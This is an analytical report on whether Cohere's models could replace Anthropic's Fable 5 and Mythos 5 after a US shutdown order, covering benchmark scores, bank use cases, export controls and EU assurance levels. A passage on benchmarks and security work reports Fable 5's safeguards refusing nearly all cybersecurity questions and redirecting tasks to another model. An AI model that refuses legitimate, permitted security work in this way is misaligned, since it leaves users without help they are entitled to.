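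This support can also bring in private customers. Hemmadi reported in April that Cohere had formed partnerships with Hanwha, Saab, Thales and TKMS, all of which have sold equipment to the Canadian military or are trying to. A foreign shipbuilder that hopes for a Canadian submarine order would have a good reason to do business with a Canadian AI company even if no American model had gone offline.

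Cohere's chief financial officer, Francois Chadwick, gave another explanation in October. According to 杨 (2026), in *Cohere正在推进一轮大规模融资，估值超200亿美元*, he said that Cohere had attracted more customers by emphasising security and efficiency as they faced rising computing costs and AI-driven hacking. This account does not mention the June order, which is notable because Chadwick sees the contracts and had good reason to mention a cause of growth that investors would remember. A short news summary may have left something out, though. Anthropic's Mythos models also contributed a good deal to the fear of hacking, so Anthropic may have helped Cohere more by showing what its technology could do than by withdrawing it.

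The shutdown could have contributed alongside any of these causes. Its most plausible effect was probably to speed up purchases already under discussion. For example, a European bank that had been testing North since March might have signed in July instead of November because its directors had read about Fable 5. It would then count as a new customer for the summer quarter, and its managers could truthfully say that they had chosen Cohere for its price and security. But Cohere would have gained only four months of revenue from the shutdown, because the bank would have signed anyway.

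### What happened to Anthropic

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November, and by the end of the day the company was worth nearly $1.3 trillion. BetaKit's *Anthropic tested the market. Will Cohere follow?* (2026) called this the largest stock market listing in history. Investors would have had reason to worry if customers had left in large numbers, but they evidently did not think that the 18-day shutdown, or the chance of another, had done the business lasting harm.

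However, a share price is indirect evidence, because it reflects profits that investors expect over many years. Some of the demand for the shares also had little to do with Anthropic's customers. Analysts thought many traders had probably sold other technology shares to buy Anthropic's. Sales by month and by country would be a much better test, because a fast-growing worldwide total could easily hide a loss of cautious European customers.

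Any move from Anthropic to Cohere is even harder to detect because the companies differ so much in size. Cohere added about $158 million of ARR in the first nine months of 2026, which is around 3% of Asplund's estimate of Anthropic's annualised revenue in July 2025. Even if all of it had come from former Anthropic customers, which it certainly did not, the loss would barely have affected Anthropic's revenue. Anthropic's success therefore shows that there was no mass departure, but it is almost useless for judging whether Cohere gained.

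Customers could also use both companies. Many businesses use models from several developers, which also helps them bargain for better prices, as Sacra points out. A company alarmed in June could have kept Fable 5 for its programmers and added Cohere for its confidential documents, so that both suppliers' sales rose. Gomez seemed to see it this way in November, when he congratulated Anthropic on its listing and wrote that "a rising tide lifts all boats". He added that he hoped Anthropic would come to support "a healthy community of competitors".

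Usage data would not settle whether customers moved to Cohere either. It usually counts requests sent over the internet to hosted models, so it could show how quickly users returned to Fable 5 in July. But most of Cohere's revenue comes from private deployments. If an insurer installed Command on disconnected computers that month, outsiders could not measure its usage, and its payments would appear publicly only as a small part of Cohere's total revenue.

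## Could Cohere's models replace Fable 5 and Mythos 5?

It is unclear how many customers moved to Cohere, but we can estimate how much capability they would have lost from test scores. One testing company tested Cohere's newest models and Fable 5 within three weeks of each other. Cohere's best model scored far below Fable 5, and nearly as far below the American models that stayed on sale during the shutdown. For some routine jobs, the difference probably mattered little. Mythos 5 never went on general sale, so independent testers could not score it.

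### What Cohere offered on 12 June

Command A+, then three weeks old, was Cohere's newest and strongest general model. It reads text and images, writes text, and can operate other software. Cohere's *Introducing Command A+* (2026) lists 48 supported languages, up from 23 for the previous model. Command A+ can take in 128,000 tokens at once, or about 190 pages.

For each token, Command A+ uses only about a ninth of its 218 billion weights. This makes it fast, but the customer's chips must still hold all the weights in memory, so Cohere also publishes a compressed version that stores each weight in 4 bits instead of 16. This shrinks the weights from about 436 gigabytes to 109, which fit on two Nvidia H100 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Cohere says the compression causes "virtually no quality degradation".

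North Mini Code, the small programming model, can run on a single H100, according to Cohere's *Introducing North Mini Code* (2026). The older Command A Translate handles 23 languages.

| Model | Main use | Weights | Minimum hardware | Licence for the free download |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command A+ | General work and AI agents | 218 billion, 25 billion in use at a time | Two H100 chips or one newer B200 | Apache 2.0 |
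| North Mini Code | Programming | 30 billion, 3 billion in use at a time | One H100 | Apache 2.0 |
| Command A Translate | Translation | 111 billion | One or two A100 or H100 chips | Non-commercial use only |

A bank could download Command A Translate to try it, but needed a contract with Cohere to use it commercially. The same was true of the company's search models, Embed 4 and Rerank 4, which Cohere's *Models Overview* lists as proprietary. Both work in more than 100 languages.

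Prices are hard to compare because Fable 5 customers paid for every token, while businesses that use Command A+ regularly can rent dedicated machines by the hour in Cohere's Model Vault or install the model privately. Developers can also use Command A+ over the internet for free up to a usage limit, and Cohere's *North Mini Code* gives the same terms for the smaller model.

### Scores from the same test

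Artificial Analysis, an independent benchmarking company, runs tests on each new model and combines the results into an "Intelligence Index". In early June the index had ten parts. One of them, Humanity's Last Exam, consists of very hard academic questions. Terminal-Bench Hard gives an AI agent programming jobs to do through a command line. GDPval-AA covers realistic professional tasks, and τ²-Bench Telecom has the model act as a customer service agent using a phone company's software.

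The table's first column of scores comes from the version of the index used until mid-June. Command A+'s score is from Artificial Analysis' *Cohere launches open weights model Command A+* (2026), North Mini Code's is from Artificial Analysis' *Cohere just released North Mini Code* (2026), and Fable 5's is from Artificial Analysis' launch-day test (2026). The others are from a 7 June copy of the ranking in MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026). The second column comes from a harder version that Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced on 16 June, during the shutdown. The announcement of that version included no score for Cohere.

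| Model | Score, early June | Score, 16 June version | Open weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 64.9 | 60 | No |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.4 | 56 | No |
| GPT-5.5 | 60.2 | 55 | No |
| MiniMax M3 | 54.7 | 44 | Yes |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.5 | 44 | Yes |
| Command A+ | 37 | Not given | Yes |
| North Mini Code | 27.6 | Not given | Yes |

Fable 5 was 3.5 points ahead of Opus 4.8 and about 28 ahead of Command A+. On this measure, a customer who replaced Fable 5 with Command A+ lost about eight times as much as one who went back to Opus 4.8. ProPakistani reported that another American model, GPT-5.5 Pro, was also a close substitute on Epoch AI's separate index, scoring 160 to Fable 5's 161.

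Cohere described its score of 37 as "outperforming other leading open models". Whether it did depends on which models count as leading, since at least three Chinese open-weight models had scored above 50 by 7 June. The Decoder's *Cohere open-sources its strongest model yet* put Command A+ roughly level with Google's Gemma 4 31B, which is about a seventh of its size.

Fable 5's score also needs qualifying, because Anthropic's safeguards passed about 8% of the tasks to Opus 4.8 when Artificial Analysis ran Fable 5 at its highest effort setting. The score is therefore a better measure of the service customers received than of the underlying model. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, Vals AI measured 93% accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions when Opus 4.8 answered whatever Fable 5 refused, but 56% when refusals counted as failures.

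An overall score also hides large differences between tasks. On Humanity's Last Exam, Fable 5 scored 53% and Command A+ about 11%. But by Cohere's measurement, Command A+ scored 85% on τ²-Bench Telecom, up from 37% for its predecessor. It could therefore follow a company's procedures and use the company's software fairly well. On 16 June, Artificial Analysis replaced that test with a harder one about banking. Artificial Analysis warns that the index may not apply directly to every use.

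The answer would therefore differ by job for a bank that uses AI to search its documents, write software and look for security flaws.

### Searching the bank's documents

Suppose a loan officer asks whether the bank may accept a leased building as security for a loan. With Cohere's models, the bank could find the answer as follows:

1. Embed has already turned every passage of the bank's policies into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings have similar numbers.
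2. Embed converts the question in the same way, and the search software picks out the 100 closest passages.
3. Rerank reads the question together with each passage and puts the most relevant ones first.
4. Command A+ reads the top five and writes an answer that cites them.

Fable 5 would mainly have improved the last step. It could also take in a million tokens, or about 1,500 pages, enough for whole policy manuals instead of five extracts. But Opus 4.8 had the same limit and was still available.

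Command A+ often declines to answer instead of making something up, which is helpful for this job. On a test of factual knowledge from Artificial Analysis, it answered only 9% of questions correctly and about 13% incorrectly, and declined the other 78%. It had the best result of any model for not making things up. A bank can use a model with little factual knowledge if the facts come from the bank's own documents. However, the test is only indirect evidence because it measured factual recall, not how faithfully models summarise a text they are given.

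No common test covers the whole process, so a bank would have to try both systems on a few hundred of its own questions. Cohere's disadvantage would probably be small on questions that a single passage answers, and larger on those that require reconciling several contradictory documents. The nearest substitute for Fable 5 was Opus 4.8, and the bank could have kept using Cohere's search models to find documents for it.

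Cohere's models could cost less. A question with 20,000 tokens of documents and a 1,000-token answer cost 25 cents with Fable 5 and half that with Opus 4.8. At 100,000 questions a month, Fable 5 would cost $25,000 a month. With a private model, the bank pays for the chips whether or not anyone uses them, so the cost per question falls as more employees use the model.

### Writing software with long-running agents

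A programming agent may work for hours. It reads the existing code, plans a change, edits several files, runs the tests and corrects what fails. Mistakes add up over such a job. If an agent gets each of 40 steps right 99% of the time, it completes the whole job without an error 67% of the time. At 95% per step, that falls to 13%. Real agents notice and repair some of their mistakes, but a modest difference between models can still decide whether an agent is useful.

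This is probably where Fable 5 added the most for ordinary customers. On the revised GDPval-AA, which covers professional tasks more broadly, it scored 1818, against 1638 for Opus 4.8 and 1531 for GPT-5.5. The scale works like chess ratings, so Fable 5's 180-point lead over Opus 4.8 means that the AI models used as judges would prefer its work about three times out of four.

Fable 5 trailed GPT-5.5 on another test, Agents' Last Exam, which consists of long tasks whose results a program can check. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone, compared with 15.8% for Opus 4.8 and 23.8% for GPT-5.5, according to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*. On all tasks, including those that the safeguards redirected to Opus 4.8, Fable 5 scored 22.0% and GPT-5.5 scored 24.0%. A bank that lost Fable 5 could therefore have switched to GPT-5.5 with little or no drop in performance on work of this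 kind.

Cohere's models were much weaker here. Command A+ solved about 25% of Terminal-Bench Hard, up from 3% for its predecessor, but Artificial Analysis found that it trailed models of similar overall ability on programming. North Mini Code scored 33.4 on Artificial Analysis's coding index, close to the 35.2 scored by Qwen3.6 35B, a Chinese model of about the same size. North Mini Code did badly on agent tasks other than programming, scoring 14% on GDPval-AA. The launch-day articles do not include Fable 5's scores on the two programming tests, so the models cannot be compared exactly.

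Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models work, notes that any test of a coding agent also measures the tools and instructions around the model, so a bank with good tools might get more out of North Mini Code than these scores suggest. The bank could reasonably use the model to explain old code, review small changes or write tests on a machine that sends no data outside the bank, but it could not expect the model to take over a job that took Fable 5 an afternoon.

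If the bank insisted on holding the weights, DeepSeek V4 Pro was a stronger choice than either Cohere model, but it needed far more hardware. Its August version has 1.7 trillion weights (Willison, 2026). Even at 4 bits each, they would take up 850 gigabytes and need at least eleven H100s. Command A+ needs two, which is an advantage for an organisation that has to buy its own chips.

### Looking for security flaws

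Fable 5 added little to the search for security flaws. Its safeguards sent cybersecurity questions to Opus 4.8, and Vals AI found that Fable 5 refused nearly all of them. A bank that used Fable 5 for this was therefore mostly getting answers from Opus 4.8, which it could keep using throughout the shutdown.

Mythos 5 had no such safeguards, so a bank in Project Glasswing lost the strongest tool of its kind. The nearest substitute was the earlier Mythos Preview, if the bank was among the partners that kept access. Otherwise it had to use Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 or an open-weight model. In Anthropic's comparison, these models had found the same minor flaws as Fable 5, but the comparison did not test the harder searches that partners wanted Mythos for.

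Cohere does not appear to have published a result on finding security flaws by June, so its models' scores can't be compared with Mythos 5's. It presented North Mini Code as suitable for code reviews, in which a model reads a proposed change and points out mistakes. The bank could run such reviews on every change, without showing its code to anyone, and catch some careless errors. Catching those is much easier than finding an unknown weakness in a payment system that experienced engineers have already checked.

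Another drawback of Command A+ for this work is that its training data ends on 1 April 2025. Unless the bank supplied it, the model had no information about flaws that researchers had published in the 14 months before the order.

### Do Cohere's customers need the best model?

Cohere bases the case for its models on performance, security and cost together, not on beating Fable 5. When it introduced Command A+, it wrote that progress in sovereign AI depended on all three, and that the goal was "not just stronger benchmarks". For a well-defined task, a better model adds no value once the work is good enough. A bank that wants a model to send incoming letters to the right one of twelve departments gains nothing from one that can also answer doctoral-level physics questions.

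Fable 5's history supports this argument. ARC Prize, which runs a well-known reasoning test, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic would have kept the secret questions for 30 days. A bank could object to sending customer files for the same reason. Days after Fable 5 returned in July with its stricter filter, some users complained that it had become worse. A private copy of Command A+ changes only when the customer installs a new model.

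Cohere can also name large organisations that accept its argument. Its customers include Royal Bank and Bell, and a 2025 funding announcement published by PSP Investments lists Ensemble Health Partners among the organisations it works with. Fujitsu's chief technology officer, Vivek Mahajan, said that Command A+'s design and performance in agent work suited Fujitsu's own sovereign AI products. Canada's innovation department also tested North before buying it.

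These deployments show that cautious buyers found Cohere's products acceptable, but they are weaker evidence of reliability, because none of these customers seems to have published error rates, savings or a comparison with another supplier's model. Cohere reported that Command A+ improved the accuracy of North's answers to workplace questions by 20% and the quality of its spreadsheet analysis by 32%. The score for using information from earlier conversations rose from 39% to 54%, which still leaves a lot of room for failure on a defined task. Cohere also compared the model only with its predecessor and used another language model to grade the results.

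A sceptic can reply that Cohere is describing customers who lost little when Fable 5 became unavailable. Fable 5 cost twice as much per token as Opus 4.8, so a company that deliberately paid for it presumably wanted abilities that Opus 4.8 lacked. A company satisfied with Command A+'s abilities had little reason to buy it. The customers who lost most were probably software firms with long-running agents and the security teams in Anthropic's Mythos programme, and Cohere had nothing comparable to offer them.

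This objection is largely right about replacing the two models, but people chose Fable 5 less carefully than it implies. Anthropic included the model in ordinary subscriptions for its first two weeks, so many users tried it just because it was available. The objection also has little bearing on a ministry that never used Fable 5 and wrote to Cohere because it feared losing access to some later model.

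Four months before the order, Patience (2026) praised Cohere's specialised models and low spending in *Cohere's Multilingual & Sovereign AI Moat Ahead of a 2026 IPO*. But he wrote that North still needed to show "significant migration wins" from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and asked whether Cohere could compete with rivals that had raised 50 times as much money.

### The gap by December 2026

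Cohere's general model fell further behind after June. At the start of December, Command A+ was still Cohere's newest, while its American competitors had each released several models. In July, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 61 on the same index where Fable 5 had scored 60, and it cost 26% less per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *Opus 5* (2026). Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed both in September. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place in late October, and GPT-6.2 Astra entered the ranking in second place in November.

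The size of the change is harder to measure, because Artificial Analysis kept making its index more difficult. The same Command A+ that scored 37 in May scored 13 in late October, according to Artificial Analysis' *Análise de inteligência, desempenho e preço do Command A+*, and 6 in November on version 5 of the index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Command A+*. Fable 5 also dropped, from 62 on 1 September (Artificial Analysis, 2026) to 50 when Artificial Analysis introduced version 4.3 later that month.

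The October score for Command A+ very probably comes from a minor revision of version 4.3, which Raschka (2026) recorded as current two days earlier. That would put Command A+ 37 points behind Fable 5, up from 28 in June. Since both models were already on sale in June, most of the nine-point increase must come from the new tests, which include more long, multi-step work. The comparison with other open-weight models is more informative. The median for large ones on version 5 was 23, almost four times Command A+'s score. North Mini Code scored 3 (Artificial Analysis, *North Mini Code*).

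For customers who wanted to hold the weights themselves, Chinese developers sharply narrowed the gap with Fable 5 over the summer. In mid-June the best open-weight models were 16 points behind it. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had reached 57 in July, three points behind Fable 5's score on the same version of the index. In August, Willison noted that Qwen 3.8 27B had scored 52. It has about an eighth as many weights as Command A+, so a bank could now run a strong private model on much less hardware.

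Cohere responded by letting customers use these models through its own products. North 2 accepts other companies' models and gives administrators spending caps and limits for each user, according to Cohere's *North 2*. Model Vault now also runs models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Mistral and others, according to Cohere's *Embed 5 and Rerank 5 Are Now Available on OpenRouter*. A customer can therefore stay on Cohere's platform while using a better language model than Cohere's. This is sensible for Cohere's business, but it is somewhat at odds with Gomez's argument that a democracy should have the second most powerful models, because several of the models on offer are Chinese.

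Cohere did improve the specialised models that matter for the bank's document search. In August it released Parse, which turns forms and PDFs into orderly text. North Small Translate handles more than 50 languages, over twice as many as Command A Translate, though the free download is again only for non-commercial use. Embed 5 and Rerank 5 followed in the autumn. Cohere reports that Embed 5 is much better than Embed 4 at finding information in financial filings, and that Rerank 5 can pick out the relevant passages in a long document, so the bank pays for fewer tokens. Cohere may well have kept up with its rivals in document search.

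Cohere also bought expertise in finding security flaws, where it had been least able to replace Mythos 5. On 13 November it completed its acquisition of AISLE, whose software automatically finds and fixes such flaws, and took on the team behind the code review tool cubic. Stanislav Fort, one of AISLE's founders, will help train Cohere's main models. Cohere did not publish a comparison of AISLE's system with Mythos when it announced the deal.

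Cohere has called North Mini Code the first member of its "next generation of powerful models", but by the start of December that generation did not include a successor to Command A+.

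## Could Washington cut off Cohere's customers too?

A bank might reasonably accept Cohere's weaker models if Washington could not take them away. The US government has no practical way to stop a model that a customer already runs on its own disconnected computers. It could probably cut off customers who reach Cohere through an American cloud company, and it could slow Cohere's work on new models by restricting its access to chips. Nothing public suggests that it plans to do either.

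### How US export law reaches foreign products

Part 734 of the Export Administration Regulations sets out which goods, software and technology US export law covers. Coverage does not by itself stop a sale. It allows the Commerce Department to require a licence, which the department does only for certain items, countries, buyers and uses. A foreign company's product can fall under the regulations in three ways:

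- **US origin or location:** The regulations cover anything of American origin, wherever it is now, and anything that is currently in the United States, whoever made it. If Cohere keeps a copy of a Canadian model on a server in Virginia, sending that copy to Munich is a US export.
- **US content:** They cover a foreign product if controlled American parts, software or technology make up more than a minimum share of its value. The threshold, which lawyers call the *de minimis* level, is 25% for most destinations and 10% for a few under heavy sanctions, such as Cuba and Iran. American content counts only if it would need a licence for that destination on its own.
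- **US technology used in production:** Under the foreign direct product rule, they cover some goods that a foreign factory makes with American technology, software or equipment, even if the goods contain nothing American.

Commerce showed in 2020 how far the direct product rule can reach, when it applied a version of it to Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and network equipment. The Taiwanese company TSMC used American equipment to make chips that Huawei had designed, so under the rule it needed a US licence to sell them to Huawei. TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders.

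A similar rule covers Nvidia's AI chips, most of which also come from TSMC. A chip shipped directly from Taiwan to Frankfurt can still fall under US export law. Commerce kept the rule's worldwide scope when it revised its chip controls in November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

It is much less clear whether these rules cover a model's weights. Suppose Cohere trains a model in Ontario on Nvidia chips and sells it to an insurer in Munich. The weights are numbers and contain no part of the chips, so the hardware does not count as American content. Cohere's installation package may include some American software, but most ordinary software needs no licence for Germany, so it does not count towards the 25%. If American engineers helped build the model, Commerce could argue that it is partly of US origin, but there is no settled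 test of how much American work would be enough.

The direct product rule is the more serious possibility. It can cover goods from a foreign plant whose main equipment is a product of American technology. A data centre full of Nvidia chips is arguably such a plant, and the model weights are its product. Commerce adopted this idea in January 2025 in its AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* describes the accompanying new controls on the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, which extended to weights that foreign companies had trained on advanced American chips.

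Command A+, Cohere's main model, is almost certainly below that limit. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six calculations per token for each weight in use. Command A+ uses 25 billion weights at a time, so each token takes about 150 billion calculations. Reaching 10²⁶ would have required nearly 670 trillion tokens, far more than developers normally use.

Commerce never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule. It announced in May 2025 that it would not, and in November 2026 it formally removed the category for model weights. But Commerce created that category without a new law from Congress, and it could try to do so again. No court appears to have decided whether weights trained abroad on American chips are a direct product of American technology.

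The regulations also exempt most software and technology that anyone can freely obtain. The free download of Command A+ very probably qualifies, which gives it better legal protection than the weights Cohere supplies privately under contract.

### What Cohere's service rests on

The table lists Cohere's main dependencies and, for each, what a customer would lose if Washington acted against Cohere or its suppliers.

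| Dependency | Could US law reach it? | Loss at once | Loss over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Yes, under the foreign direct product rule | None on machines already installed | Replacements, extra capacity and better new models |
| Data centres used for training | Yes, if they are in the United States or an American company runs them; elsewhere mainly through their chips | None | New models arrive later or are weaker |
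| American cloud hosts | Yes, by an order to the cloud company, though the use of export law for this is untested in court | Access to the model | The time and money needed to move |
| Staff and offices in the United States | Yes, under the ordinary export rules | Some technical help | Slower development |
| American investors | Hardly, except through sanctions | None | Less money for new models |
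| Weights on the customer's machines | Doubtful, and hard to enforce | None | The model ages |
| Updates | Yes, if Cohere sends them from the United States; otherwise untested | None | New versions and fixes |

Cohere can do least about its dependence on chips. Nvidia's main rival, AMD, is also American. Huawei makes AI chips too, but the Commerce Department warned in May 2025 that using them could break US export rules, because Huawei had probably relied on American technology to develop or make them. A customer could still run a small model slowly on ordinary processors, but Cohere could not train a competitive new model on them.

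Commerce usually applies chip controls when someone sells or moves a chip. On 31 May 2026 it issued guidance that sellers need a licence to supply advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the buyer is elsewhere (Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*). The guidance did not require data centres to stop using chips they already had, or suppliers to stop servicing those chips, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*. If Washington treated Canada the same way, Cohere's existing services would continue, but its rivals would train their next models on newer chips that Cohere could not get.

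Cohere has no data centres of its own, so it depends on the companies that run them as well as on the chips inside. Dina reported that Cohere plans to invest about $1.2 billion in computing infrastructure in Canada by 2030. Using a Canadian-owned data centre would avoid dependence on an American owner that might have to obey a US order, but Cohere would still need Nvidia's next generation of chips.

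Customers who use Cohere's models on Amazon's, Microsoft's, Google's or Oracle's cloud are the most exposed, because those companies are American and must obey US orders even when their servers are in Frankfurt. Commerce could send Microsoft a letter like the one Lutnick sent Anthropic, though it would raise the same doubts about whether remote use is an export. Under sanctions law, the president can also declare a national emergency and forbid American companies to provide services to a named company or country. Adobe suspended its services in Venezuela in 2019 because of such an order.

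A smaller risk comes from North, which customers can connect to other companies' models. A bank that had connected North to Fable 5 would have lost access to that model during the shutdown, while Cohere's own models continued to work.

Cohere could move work out of its San Francisco and New York offices if it had to, though the move would be disruptive. It already has engineers in Canada and Europe, and Gomez lives in London, where the company recently enlarged its office, according to eNCA. Under the deemed export rules, an American order could stop a San Francisco engineer from sharing controlled code with a colleague in Toronto, or with a Canadian in the same office.

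Cohere's American shareholders give Washington less leverage. A minority shareholder cannot switch off a model, and the US government has no general power to direct a Canadian company through its American investors. Nvidia, which holds a stake in Cohere, could do far more harm by no longer supplying chips than by selling its shares.

### Two customers in Munich

Suppose Washington bars American companies from dealing with Cohere, and two German insurers use Cohere's models to summarise claims. One runs Command A+ on two Nvidia chips on its own premises, and the other uses it through Microsoft's cloud.

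The insurer with its own machines would notice no change on the first day. After a year, the model would be noticeably out of date, since its training data already ends in April 2025. This matters little for summarising a claim that contains all the relevant facts, but it matters a lot for writing software with tools that change every few months. After several years, the chips would begin to fail, and the insurer might have trouble replacing them.

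Cohere might still be able to get new versions to customers. If its online store ran on an American cloud, the store could close, but the compressed version of Command A+ takes up only 109 gigabytes, and Cohere could send a model of that size from Toronto on a portable drive. Washington might call this an illegal export of weights trained on American chips, but no court has decided that question.

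The insurer's legal position may be weaker than its technical one, because Cohere's standard licence for customers who buy through a partner lets Cohere end their access over US export laws. An insurer with an office in New York might also stop using the software voluntarily rather than risk American penalties over a tool that summarises claims. The free download avoids the licence problem but not the risk of penalties.

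The insurer on Microsoft's cloud could lose the model within hours, as Fable 5's customers did. The insurer could download Command A+ and install it elsewhere if it had suitable chips, engineers and copies of its data. Otherwise it would need weeks or months to get them.

A German company such as Deutsche Telekom could run the model for the second insurer instead, which would leave Washington with no American cloud company to instruct. Washington could threaten Deutsche Telekom's future supply of chips or its large American mobile phone business, but that would mean a serious dispute with Germany rather than just a letter to Microsoft.

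### The chip rule of 19 November

A new American rule shows that export controls can affect how companies use computers outside the United States. It targets Chinese companies that rent advanced chips in other countries because they cannot buy them. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. The Commerce Department first imposed those restrictions in October 2022 and revised them a year later in the bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).

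The rule requires a licence to supply or transfer advanced chips anywhere in the world if the supplier knows they will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to certain companies. These are companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

Commerce measures computing power by multiplying a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. The limit is 12 million on this scale. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so about 760 of them reach the limit. A data centre in Ontario that rented 1,000 H100s to the Canadian branch of a Chinese company would exceed it. Splitting the chips between two sites that share work over a network would not avoid the limit, because Commerce would count both sites together.

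The *de minimis* exemption does not apply, so the rule still covers chips built into a foreign company's server. It also covers later changes of use. If the Ontario data centre bought its chips for a Canadian bank and then rented them to a Chinese company, it could need a licence even if the chips never moved. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions", Morrison Foerster reported. The law firm called some of Commerce's claims about the legal status of earlier arrangements contestable.

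In the June order, Lutnick tried to control access to a model directly, whereas the new rule controls chips and makes their supply depend on who will use them. This gives Commerce a stronger legal basis, since chips are physical goods that the regulations already cover. It is also the method Washington would most likely use against a foreign AI developer, which needs chips but does not have to obey a letter from Lutnick.

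The rule does not target Canada. Cohere has its headquarters in Toronto and no Chinese parent, so its own use of a data centre does not count towards the limit. But the rule also changed licence requirements for countries where Cohere has customers or suppliers, and some of those changes could affect the company indirectly.

Humain, for example, is due to provide Cohere with computing power in Saudi Arabia from late 2027. The rule restored licence requirements for a group of countries that includes Saudi Arabia. If Humain needs more advanced American chips for this work, as seems likely, Washington could delay the project by refusing or postponing a licence, without mentioning Cohere or Canada.

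The rule also added licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. A Singaporean bank that wants to install Command A+ privately may therefore depend on an American licence to get the two chips it needs. An American bank's branch in Singapore can qualify for an exemption. Private deployment protects the Singaporean bank from a later shutdown only after it has the chips.

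### Would Washington want to?

In June the US government restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because it feared what hackers or foreign spies could do with them. Cohere's Command A+ is much weaker, and anyone can download several Chinese models that are better than it. Washington would gain almost no security by cutting off a German insurer from Cohere's current models.

This could change if Cohere built a much stronger model. In November it acquired experts in finding security flaws, and a Canadian system as capable as Mythos 5 would worry American officials. They would have less legal power over that system than they had over Anthropic's models, but they could put pressure on Cohere through its chips, its cloud hosts and the Canadian government. Cohere is safest from American interference while its models are too weak to replace the ones Washington restricted.

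For now, Washington seems more likely to affect Cohere's customers indirectly than to issue an order against Cohere. The trade negotiations between Canada and the United States could turn hostile, or a rule aimed at China could make chips scarce in a country where Cohere needs them. Customers can prepare for either by buying spare chips and keeping their own copy of the model.

### What Ottawa could do

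A customer that leaves an American supplier for Cohere also becomes exposed to Canadian export controls. Under the Export and Import Permits Act, the government can add goods and technology to a control list, and exporters then need a permit to send them abroad. Canada does not appear to have used this power to restrict an AI model. If it did, an order could stop both Cohere's hosted service and its updates to customers who run its models privately, but it could not erase a copy already in Munich.

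Canadian law also supports American export policy to some extent. Canada's control list includes most US-origin goods and technology that have not been substantially changed since leaving the United States. A general permit lets exporters send many of them to most countries, but the listing helps stop companies from using Canada to get around American controls.

Washington could also persuade Ottawa to cut off Cohere's customers, instead of ordering Cohere to do it. The Netherlands restricted exports of some chipmaking machines to China in 2023 after years of American pressure on the Dutch government and on ASML, which makes the machines. Canada relies on the United States for trade and defence even more than the Netherlands does, so a German ministry cannot assume that Ottawa would always decide independently of Washington.

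Canada has strong reasons to resist a request to cut off European customers. It has put public money into Cohere, and Carney has told other countries not to rely on a single supplier. If Ottawa cut off Cohere's customers in Germany, it would remove their main reason to buy from Canada. Ottawa is more likely to join the United States in restricting exports to China or Russia, which most European governments would support.

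### The EU's four levels

The European Union may soon require its public bodies to judge such risks by common rules. The European Commission's draft *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) would divide cloud services into four "Union assurance levels". Public bodies would have to use services rated at least level 1. National governments would choose level 2, 3 or 4 for work that helps to preserve public order, in sectors such as energy, health and defence.

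The European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) contain the detailed criteria. The last column below is an assessment of Cohere's chances, because Cohere has not yet gone through the procedure.

| Level | Main requirements | Could a service with Cohere's models qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The provider has a base in the EU and normally keeps its equipment and customers' data there | Very probably |
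| 2 | Staff are also in the EU, and an auditor confirms that a foreign owner cannot disrupt the service or impose foreign sanctions on it | Probably, with changes to Cohere's contracts |
| 3 | Staff are EU citizens, and the provider is under EU control or the control of a country the Commission has approved | Possibly, through a European operator or if the Commission approves Canada |
| 4 | The provider is under EU control without exception, and no foreign company controls how its software develops | Doubtful |

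Even Level 2 would require Cohere to change some of its practices. A foreign owner must not be able to make the service comply with another country's sanctions or similar measures unless EU or national law accepts them. Cohere's right to end a customer's access because of US export law would be hard to reconcile with this rule. The provider must also have a plan for moving to other software if a foreign government imposes restrictions.

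At level 3, ownership becomes decisive. Cohere's planned second headquarters in Berlin would help show that it has a base in the EU, but not who controls it. The auditor would ask where the top managers work, who can appoint directors or block decisions, and who owns at least 5% of the company. A provider has to disclose a 5% stake but is not disqualified by it. The auditor would also look for suppliers or lenders that can influence Cohere's strategy because it depends on them so heavily, which might lead to questions about Nvidia.

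Cohere would very probably fail this test if it ran the service itself. Its existing shareholders are due to hold about 90% of the company after the merger with Aleph Alpha. The merger had still not closed when Stan wrote about it in October. Cohere has also promised the Canadian government that it will keep its headquarters in Canada, which makes a transfer of control to Europe even less likely.

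The Commission could solve the problem by approving Canada. Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026) explains that this exception exists only at level 3. Canada meets some of the conditions fairly well. The EU has recognised its privacy law for businesses as adequate, and a trade agreement gives European companies access to many Canadian public contracts. But an approved country must also have no measures that could force a provider to disrupt its service or to apply sanctions that EU law does not accept. Canada has laws on export controls and sanctions. A strict reading of this condition would exclude almost every country, so Canada's approval would depend largely on how the Commission interpreted it.

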